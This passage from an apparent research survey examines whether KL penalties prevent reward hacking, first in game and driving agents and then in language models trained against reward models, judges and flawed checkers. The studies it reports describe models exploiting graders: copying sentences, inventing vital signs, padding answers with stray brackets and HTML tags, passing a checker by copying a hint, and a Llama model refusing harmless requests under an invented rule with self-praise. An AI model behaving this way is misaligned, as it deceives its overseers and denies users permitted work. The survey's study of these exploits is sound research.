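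A penalty can help agents settle on the human convention. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each earns a reward of 1 if both keep right or both keep left. The cars share one policy, and a policy-first penalty with weight β pulls it toward human drivers, who keep right 99 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, training can settle on either convention, and if it settles on left, the cars keep left 99.5 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, only the human convention is stable.

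The penalty barely reduces reward here because an agent playing among copies of itself earns the same reward under either convention. An exploit is harder to prevent because it earns more reward than the intended behavior. If a penalty works by making an agent compatible with people, agents trained with and without it should do about equally well among copies of themselves, but the penalized agent should do better among people.

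### Human-like search in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies even though only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk, so they can only signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of the number of centers they hold, divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Seven equally strong players would each average a score of about 14.3 percent.

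Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied a KL penalty while the agent was choosing its moves, not while it was training. Their method, piKL, gives each player the objective

U(p) = u(p) − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where u(p) is the player's expected score given what the others do, p₀ is a policy trained to imitate human players, and λ is the penalty coefficient. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy and simulates many rounds of choices. After each round, it updates every player's probabilities by a rule that Bakhtin and colleagues write as

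p(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + λ · ln p₀(a)] / (κ + λ) )

Here Q(a) is how well action a would have done on average against the other players' choices so far, and κ shrinks as the rounds continue. Once κ is negligible, the rule reduces to p₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is also the optimum when training with a KL penalty.

The search does not change the network's parameters, so here the penalty cannot serve to prevent forgetting. Jacob and colleagues contrast their purpose with AlphaStar's and say they use the KL term to approximate human play better.

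They measured how well the agent played and how often its most likely move was the one a person had made. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalized search on both measures, by roughly 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that has a similar penalty built in. Search raised the accuracy of predicting moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent for Go professionals. When they weakened the pull toward human play too far, accuracy fell to 52.4 percent in chess and 57.1 percent in Go. People plan ahead, so a program that plans a little can resemble them more closely than one that only imitates their moves. The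 penalty implicit in this search puts the reference policy before the trained policy, the reverse of the order in the Diplomacy penalty, but Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form was not critical for their purposes.

Another possible explanation for the improvement in Diplomacy scores is that the penalty steered the search away from positions that people rarely reach. The search used a network trained on human games to estimate how good a position is, and that network may be less accurate in those positions. The penalty would then be preventing a kind of exploit, but the experiment did not test for this.

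### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues brought the penalty into reinforcement learning to train an agent called Diplodocus. When it plans, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1, to represent people who play in different ways. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. The penalty therefore mostly affects how the agent expects others to play, and leaves it almost free to choose the move it expects to score best.

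Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. BRBot, another of the agents, trained against simulated players that imitated people, with no penalty for departing from human play itself. DORA learned entirely from self-play, without human data.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
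|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalties in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalties in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so both versions of Diplodocus did clearly better than DORA but not clearly better than BRBot. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

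Starting from networks trained on human games was not enough to keep an agent compatible with human play. DNVI, an agent similar to DORA, started this way but had no penalty for moving away from those networks. In games among a varied group of AI agents, DNVI scored 15 percent, DORA 13 percent and Diplodocus 28 to 29 percent. Both DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting human moves during training, while the version of Diplodocus with stronger penalties kept its accuracy high.

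If the penalty is meant to keep the agent close to human play, the reference policy also has to stay fixed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, keeps the same imitation policy throughout so that the agent doesn't drift away from human conventions. Resetting the reference, as is done in some language model training, would allow that drift.

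### Driving among recorded drivers

Driving also depends on shared expectations, but an agent may practice with copies of itself that react faster than people or tolerate smaller gaps. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained agents in simulated traffic scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real roads. A car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination within eight seconds and 0 otherwise. It disappeared from the scene if it hit another car or left the road.

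The reference policy learned from just 30 minutes of human driving and comes first in the KL divergence. The penalty has a weight of 0.06, and ordinary reinforcement learning has a weight of 0.94. The table shows results on 10,000 scenes not used in training, first with the agent controlling every car and then with it controlling one car among replays of human drivers.

| Other cars | Penalty | Reached destination | Left road | Collided |
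|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | No | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Copies of the agent | Yes | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Recorded drivers | No | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Recorded drivers | Yes | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty made little difference to collisions among copies but almost halved collisions with recorded drivers, as we would expect if it makes cars more compatible with people. The contrast was sharper where paths crossed. There, unpenalized cars collided with recorded drivers 40 to 65 percent of the time, while the penalized cars' collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than among copies. The penalized cars also stayed much closer to the routes and speeds of the people they replaced.

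The penalty made cars leave the road slightly more often, probably because the reference policy was poor. Even replaying the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time, because the software had to infer those actions from imprecise position data. The recorded drivers cannot brake or swerve to avoid the agent, so the test only roughly approximates driving among people.

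Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at a much larger scale, with 20 billion steps of practice, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They added a reward of −1 for collisions and for leaving the road. With a reference policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving, collisions that were the agent's fault fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent of test scenes with recorded drivers. The agent left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent, and its overall success rate barely changed. These agents learned from scratch, so they had no earlier skills for the penalty to preserve.

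The penalized agent's collisions were also much less severe. About 50 of the unpenalized agent's 213 at-fault collisions (23 percent) changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of the penalized agent's 62 (2 percent). The unpenalized agent finished its trips in 38 steps on average, and the penalized agent took 64. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so an agent gains by arriving as early as possible, while people are content to arrive on time.

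*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency to accelerate unnaturally toward the goal. The researchers trained small driving agents with a policy-first penalty toward a large model of human driving, and added a reward for actions that the model considered likely. The agents' score on Waymo's realism measure, which compares simulated speeds, interactions and use of the road with recorded driving, rose from 0.710 to 0.741. With this guidance, the researchers could also drop the reward for reaching the goal without losing performance. Because the experiment changed the reward and the penalty together, it does not show that the penalty alone caused the improvement.

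### Fine-tuning a driver that already imitates people

Other projects start from a cloned driving policy and fine-tune it, much as developers do with language models. Of these, *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses exploits most clearly. Its model plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the reward depends on how closely the path matches alternatives that human raters have scored.

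The standard version of this score has two loopholes. It checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the rest of the path is not checked. It also uses whichever of up to three rated paths gives the best result, so a model can learn to aim for the easiest one. Lu and colleagues closed both loopholes in the training reward by checking the position every second and combining the rated paths using fixed weights that the model could not influence.

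They also kept a KL penalty toward the cloned policy, with a small coefficient of 0.002. The standard score on unseen scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21, compared with 8.13 for the human drivers. Since this model was trained on the repaired reward, its success does not show whether the penalty would have kept it away from the loopholes. The final evaluation still used the standard score, which has both loopholes.

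Other papers use the penalty for a more general purpose. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses it to keep a driving model from deteriorating through "excessive exploration" as it learns from moments when human drivers had to take over. *Apollo World* (2026) combines a penalty coefficient of 0.3 with continued training on recorded driving to keep simulated traffic consistent with the recordings. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a coefficient of 0.04 and evaluates the resulting traffic with Waymo's realism score.

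*RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes a traffic model with that realism score as the reward, then reports an improvement in the same score. The improvement alone does not rule out the possibility that the model learned to exploit the score.

### Wrong reward or wrong partners

Whether failure with human partners counts as an exploit depends on what went wrong in training. Cornelisse and colleagues blame "reward underspecification". If an agent is rewarded only for arriving safely, it might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road and still earn the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky similarly say they lacked the true reward and relied on imitation to supply the missing parts. On this view, the agent has exploited an incomplete reward. Another project, GIGAFLOW, also supports this view, since it obtained naturalistic driving with nine separately tuned reward terms, along with varied training conditions.

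The opposing view is that the reward was right and the agent practiced with the wrong partners. A Diplomacy score means the same thing whether the other players are people or programs. If an agent does well among copies of itself but plays badly with people, its score is lower with people, so the reward reflects the failure. The agent has learned to do well in situations unlike those it later faces.

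Changing the training partners while keeping the reward the same would help decide between the two explanations. BRBot comes close to this test in Diplomacy. It had no penalty on its own moves, but it trained with agents that imitated people, and it scored 23 percent in the tournament, compared with 13 percent for DORA. The comparison is not exact because the two bots differed in other ways, but it suggests that training with the wrong partners explains most of DORA's failure.

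The driving results are more mixed. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained agents directly among recorded human drivers. Without a penalty, this reduced the rate of collisions with such drivers in unseen scenes from 27.3 to 19.5 percent. Adding the penalty reduced it to 11.4 percent. The penalty therefore helped even when the agent trained among human drivers. It may have supplied something missing from the reward, or helped the agent cope with unfamiliar scenes.

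Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, under which reward hacking leaves true reward below the base policy's level, also does not settle whether Cornelisse and Vinitsky's unpenalized self-play agent was reward hacking. Among recorded drivers, the agent reached its destination 67 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for their cloned policy, but it collided 27 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent. It was reward hacking only if the true reward gives collisions enough weight to put the agent below the cloned policy.

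Misjudging what a human driver will do and speeding are better treated as separate problems. The misjudgment comes mainly from inadequate practice, and the natural remedy is to train with better partners. Speeding is closer to an exploit, because arriving early raises the discounted reward no matter who else is on the road. The drop in severe collisions may therefore be modest evidence that an exploit was suppressed, although directly penalizing excessive speed might have achieved the same result.

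### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions to the main comparisons in this group.

| Comparison | Did the unpenalized agent use an exploit? | Was there a separate measure of the goal? | Did only the penalty differ? | What else could explain the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | None reported | The reward was already winning | Yes | Exploration, retained strategies |
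| piKL in Diplomacy | None reported | Yes, game results and human moves | Yes | Avoiding errors in estimated scores |
| Diplodocus and DORA | None reported | Yes, games with people | No | More realistic partners in training |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Disputable | Yes, recorded drivers | Yes | Correcting for unrealistic partners |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Speeding, arguably | Yes, recorded drivers and crash severity | Yes | Correcting for unrealistic partners |

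AlphaStar and Diplodocus became stronger with the penalty, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents improved at similar rates with and without it while their driving styles diverged, so slower learning doesn't convincingly explain any of these results. An experimenter could test how much of the driving benefit comes from suppressing an exploit by removing the advantage of arriving early and repeating the comparison. If the penalty then made little difference to severe collisions, its earlier benefit would have come mostly from restraining speed.

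## Language models trained against learned reward models and judges

The idea that the KL penalty defends against reward hacking comes mainly from work on language models. No formula measures whether a text is helpful or well written, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of several texts a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these predictions as the reward. Newer projects often replace the reward model with a judge, a language model instructed to grade answers. Both provide proxy rewards, and a policy trained against either may find texts that score higher than they should.

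### From melodies to reward models

The papers that established the penalty gave several reasons for it, and the earliest put keeping learned information first. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies, then improved it by reinforcement learning on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key. They penalized KL divergence from the original network, with the trained policy as the first argument. They aimed to improve the melodies "while maintaining information originally learned from data, as well as sample diversity". They gave imperfect rewards as a second reason, noting that keeping learned information matters more when the true reward is unavailable.

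Their measurements match that order. A network trained on the rules alone chose notes that were, on average, about as unlikely under the original network as random notes. The networks trained with their method stayed closer to the original. Listeners preferred these networks' melodies to the original network's. However, the listening test left out the network trained on the rules alone, so it could not show whether staying close had prevented bad music that scored well.

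An exploit did appear in a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, where the model could collect reward by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over or a long chain of carbons. Jaques and colleagues do not say whether the penalty was active when they saw this. They fixed it by adding deductions to the reward for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. Even then the model favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attribute this partly to the original network, which already assigned carbon a high probability. A penalty for leaving that network does little to prevent an exploit that the network already makes likely.

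In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty used by Jaques and colleagues to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They listed three purposes for it. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the output varied. It also stops the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. Finally, it was part of the task itself when the model had to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style. People judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

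The second purpose is the original safety argument. A reward model learns from texts that the starting policy wrote, so its scores are most trustworthy for similar texts. The third purpose is harder to classify because cheerful nonsense could indicate either an exploit or a lost skill.

The same paper contains an early case of questionable behavior that persisted despite the penalty. A model trained to summarize news articles and Reddit posts became what the researchers call a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84 percent of cases for news and 96 percent for Reddit. The copied sentences were usually accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelers had been rewarding something other than the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because copying is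 quick to check.

Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid could not have prevented the copying. The researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's new summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy trained, so the reward model's training data included plenty of copying. Its mistake came from the labelers. The starting model also copied occasionally, and training could amplify that habit.

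### Which reasons later papers kept

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the first two purposes, variety and closeness to texts the reward model has seen. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives nearly the same two. Later accounts differ. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says the penalty avoids distribution collapse, as Korbak and colleagues had argued. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites Ziegler and colleagues for RLHF and says only that the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives stability, fluency and preventing reward hacking as reasons for the penalty.

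Two works from 2026 give only the safety reason for the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces it because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2020 summarization paper for "preventing reward hacking", which fairly describes the second purpose given in that paper but omits the first. They also credit that paper with introducing the penalty to RLHF, although Ziegler and colleagues had used it a year earlier.

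The wording also changed, from keeping a policy within the reward model's valid range to "preventing reward hacking." The first describes a mechanism, which an experimenter can check by measuring the reward model's accuracy as the policy moves, while the second describes a result that the penalty may or may not achieve.

OpenAI used a KL penalty to train InstructGPT, a 2022 model, but the model still got worse on public language benchmarks. As Lambert describes, the developers added a separate term to the objective, ordinary next-word prediction on pretraining text, to restore the lost skills. The KL penalty applied only to replies to the training prompts, much as the penalty in NetHack applied only to the levels the agent visited.

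### When a rare exploit wins anyway

The safety argument assumes that a policy near its starting point will seldom do what the starting point seldom did. The formula for the penalized optimum shows how far that can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer half the time and an exploit one time in a thousand. The honest answer earns a reward of 1, the exploit 2, and everything else 0. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit against the honest answer are

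(0.001 / 0.5) · exp( (2 − 1) / β )

The two are equally likely when exp(1/β) = 500, or β = 1/ln 500 ≈ 0.16. At smaller β, the exploit is more common.

| β | Probability of honest answer | Probability of exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If only the honest answer has real value, the true reward equals the probability of giving that answer. As the penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.92 and then collapses. A well-chosen penalty therefore helps a lot here, but halving the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a mostly honest policy into one that almost always cheats.

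In general, the exploit becomes more likely than the honest answer when β falls below the exploit's reward advantage divided by ln(h/e), where h and e are the reference probabilities of the honest answer and the exploit. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of h/e, a low reference probability protects only weakly against an exploit. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million, a thousand times rarer than in the example, still becomes more likely than the honest answer once β falls below 0.076. Doubling the exploit's reward advantage doubles the threshold.

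The same arithmetic applies when a developer limits the distance directly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting policy, so for some tasks they adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a chosen divergence, 6 for vivid writing and 10 for cheerful writing. A policy that always uses an exploit with a reference probability of one in a thousand has a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9, so a target of 6 would rule it out but a target of 10 would not.

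*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a more general case, with one good answer and many bad ones that a judge overrates. It points out that such a judge looks accurate when tested on the starting model's output. If bad answers make up a fraction ε of that output and the judge scores each one 2 points too high, its mean squared error is only 4ε. With ε at 0.001, a developer who checked the judge on a few hundred typical answers would probably miss the problem.

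They also calculated the penalized optimum exactly for a language model answering trivia questions. A user first states a wrong answer, and the model can give either that answer or the correct one. The judge is instructed to reward agreement with the user. The starting model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.7 percent at the optimum with a penalty coefficient of 0.25. No training took place, so instability and forgetting cannot explain the increase. However, the exploit was built in deliberately, and the 37.7 percent figure depends on this judge and coefficient.

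Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the judge before training against it, using expert labels on a small number of outputs. Samples from the starting model rarely contain the answers that the judge overrates, so labeling 256 of them still left the error above 33 percent. The paper's method, envelope sampling, instead draws from the outputs that an optimized model might plausibly produce, with extra weight on the rare ones. With the same number of labels, it reduced the error to 2.1 percent.

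The result was similar for a model trained to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, and some notes contained invented ones. Correcting the judge with eight notes from the starting model did not help, and the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent after training. When the judge was corrected with eight notes from envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0 percent. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, did the labeling and the final evaluation. The training method, direct preference optimization, aims at the same KL-penalized optimum in both cases, so the difference came from the judge.

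A penalty can make bad behavior harder to remove. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* notes that, once training nears the optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the total of reward and penalty.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A large enough coefficient always suppresses the exploit in the threshold example, but no coefficient does so with the heavy-tailed errors examined in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso). The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error, and classifies the error by how quickly large values become rare under the reference policy. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

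Suppose that a text from the reference policy has an error above t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise its average reward by 10 by choosing texts with errors above 1,000 just 1 percent of the time. The reference policy produces such texts one time in a million, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. Larger errors require less divergence. If the policy chooses texts with errors above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 texts, and the KL divergence drops to 0.00015. A chi-squared penalty, the alternative that Laidlaw and colleagues favor, depends on the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities and would be about 100 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^−t, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large the errors were.

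A policy can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Almost all of its texts are ordinary, so its true value hardly improves. The normalizing constant Z in the formula for the penalized optimum is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

The result proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Training may never sample a text that the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts. The result also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, which include any judge's score out of ten. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error.

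More encouragingly, they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty leads to optimal policies with higher and higher true value. This result depends heavily on independence. The threshold example meets the first condition, because its rewards are bounded, but not the second, because the large error falls on the answer that has no value. For a language model trained against a judge, such correlation is probably a bigger concern than heavy tails, since whatever fools the judge often makes the answer worse.

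### More than stopping early?

A penalty can reduce exploitation merely by slowing training, so a strict test compares the true reward of policies trained with and without the penalty at the same distance from the starting policy. If the penalized policy does better, the penalty has steered training toward better texts. If they do equally well, the developer could have got the same benefit by stopping the unpenalized training sooner.

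Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of texts, trained policies against these proxies, and used the gold model's score as the true reward. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

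Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty coefficient did not measurably change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, although penalized runs earned more proxy reward there. They likened the penalty's effect on the gold score to that of early stopping, but warned that the result might depend heavily on training settings. There is no theoretical reason to expect the penalty to do more, since the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward available at its distance, however the policy earns it.

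*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen judges learned to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, almost all the policies trained against them earned high scores from them, but the policies' scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

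The researchers then added a KL penalty to one of these runs, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reported similar reward hacking at every setting. They also wrote that policies earned high scores from the training judge when the coefficient was larger than 0.01. A stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". The conclusion about the gold judge's scores does not depend on that sentence.

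The sweep is also less thorough than it looks, because the training method, GRPO, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If that scaling is taken at face value, a coefficient of 0.1 lets the odds of one answer over another grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, when its reward is one standard deviation higher. In the threshold example, an exploit with that advantage wins at any coefficient below 0.16, and every coefficient in the sweep is below that. The experiment is good evidence that coefficients in this range do not prevent the exploitation, but it does not show what a much stronger penalty would do or how much improvement it would sacrifice.

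Liu and colleagues also found that a policy could learn to exploit the gold judge itself. When they trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the policies scored well with the gold judge too. But one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that it could not write essays, and the gold judge gave this reply top marks. The same model scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with a different judge, above several much stronger models.

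Liu and colleagues trained these policies without a KL penalty, so their results do not show whether a penalty would have prevented the exploit. But in any experiment where a model replaces human judgment, a high gold score can itself result from an exploit. Here, only reading the answers revealed the exploit.

### Penalty, resets and gradient regularization

The best evidence for the penalty comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who compared it with two alternatives. One is resetting the reference policy during training, as *Scaling Up RL* did. The other, gradient regularization, uses no reference policy. It is based on the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change, such as a missing bracket, changes the score a lot, while real quality changes more gradually. The method therefore penalizes how steeply the reward changes with the network's parameters. To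 estimate this, it computes the usual update, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the update again on the same answers, and compares the two.

In one set of experiments, models learned to follow instructions using a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. In another set, models solved grade-school math problems, and a small language model that was given the correct answer graded their answers from 1 to 5. True reward was the share of test problems solved. The table gives all results in percent, by number of parameters.

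| Method | Instructions, 0.5 billion | Instructions, 1.5 billion | Instructions, 3 billion | Math, 0.5 billion | Math, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | not reported | not reported |
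| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The penalty clearly helped the larger math model. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, accuracy rose from 37.5 percent to 55.5 percent, while without the penalty it fell to almost nothing. The two runs' other listed training settings were the same. Exploitation of the judge explains the collapse better than forgotten arithmetic does. In the smaller model, for which the researchers plot both measures, the judge's scores shot up while accuracy peaked early, and the answers filled with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. This comes close to the test that the Minecraft and NetHack experiments lacked, because an exploit was available, the unpenalized agent used it, and a separate measure showed the harm to accuracy.

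The smaller model's result is less encouraging, since the penalty raised its accuracy by only 3.5 points, about the same as the variation between runs. The larger model's result apparently comes from a single run.

In the instruction experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalized models still did better than the unregularized ones at all three sizes. If the penalty only halted progress at a good moment, this advantage should have mostly disappeared. Part of it may come from tuning, though, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while the unregularized runs had no penalty strength to tune. Results also varied widely when they repeated the whole procedure for the middle-sized model, starting with new supervised and reward models, with the penalized policies' win rates ranging from 25.1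 to 38.5 percent.

### Why resets can reduce reward errors

Reference resets are hard to reconcile with the safety argument. In theory, five rounds with a penalty coefficient of 0.3 allow as much departure from the original model as one round with 0.06. If closeness to the original were what protected true reward, both setups should do equally well.

Ackermann and colleagues tried both methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to measure true reward. At the point where theory predicts that the two policies match, they had earned similar proxy reward, but the one trained with resets had a significantly higher gold score. No fixed coefficient did as well as resets. Shrinking the coefficient in step with the rounds helped, but it still did not match them. Resets raised the win rate for three of four models, from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, from 68.5 to 76.4 and from 54.1 to 70.2.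 The fourth model's win rate barely changed, going from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

Their explanation is that the reward model's accuracy depends on where the policy ends up, not only on how far it has moved. In each round, the reward soon stops rising. If training continues, the policy drifts toward a region where the reward is flatter and the reward model agrees better with the gold model. The next round starts there, and its penalty keeps the policy near that region instead of near the original model. The measurements fit this account, since the steepness of the reward and the reward model's error fell together within each round.

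This partly supports the reason that Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019. The policy needs to stay where the reward model is accurate, and the reward model is accurate near the starting policy because it learned from that policy's texts. But other regions can be better. Resets led to better ones in the summarization task, and gradient regularization, which doesn't refer to any starting policy, did better than the penalty in every comparison in the table. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, however, that gradient regularization could lead the policy into a broad, flat region where the reward model is wrong.

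Collecting new labels as the policy changes is another way to keep a reward model accurate. In the 2019 summarization experiments, labelers preferred a policy trained this way in roughly two-thirds of comparisons on Reddit posts, over one whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's texts. This method requires more human labor than a penalty, and it cannot correct the labelers' own mistakes.

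### Strength and length of training

Liu and colleagues found that penalty coefficients of up to 0.1 did not stop exploitation of a judge, while Ackermann and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.05 made a large difference. These results disagree less than they first appear to, because different projects scale their rewards differently, which makes their coefficients hard to compare. Ackermann and colleagues' version of GRPO, for instance, does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Dividing by it magnifies tiny differences in reward when a group of answers all score nearly the same, so the same coefficient restrains the policy less.

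Training length matters at least as much. The formula for the optimum describes where training ends if it continues long enough, but real runs may stop well short of that. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the calculated optimum and found a significant gap after two million texts. Further training closed most of that gap.

Exploits can appear late in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly as they discovered the false refusals. Ackermann and colleagues trained their instruction-following models for at most 1,000 steps. Continuing the larger math run for several times as long, with the penalty still in place, would help show whether the model's 55.5 percent accuracy is stable or the brackets and HTML tags eventually return.

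## Language models trained against flawed automatic checkers

Reward models and judges give graded scores, so an exploit can score higher than an honest answer. For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An exploit is then any wrong answer that passes. It earns the same reward as a correct answer, so changing the penalty coefficient cannot favor the correct answer over the exploit.

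### How wrong answers pass

Many checkers test too little. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small coding model before any reinforcement learning and found that about 15 percent of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Unlike random grading mistakes, these errors do not average out, because the same wrong program passes every time.

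Some checkers read only part of the answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but their checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying it always passed. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's answers passed 99.4 percent of the time but were correct 2.2 percent of the time.

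A checker can also measure the wrong property. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control program allows or blocks a request. One checker rewarded explanations whose cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. It also gave partial credit, so a padded explanation could outscore a precise one that missed something. The model learned to cite about eight facts when only three mattered. Its score from the checker reached 0.94, while an exact measure of the explanations' accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another checker scored only whether the model wrote "allow" or "block" correctly, which it nearly always did. Because the answers received the same score, 137 of 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and accuracy hardly changed.

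### Equal rewards keep their odds

Consider one problem with a correct answer g and an exploit h, both worth a reward of 1. At the optimum of the penalized objective, their odds are

p(h) / p(g) = [ p₀(h) · exp(1/β) / Z ] / [ p₀(g) · exp(1/β) / Z ] = p₀(h) / p₀(g)

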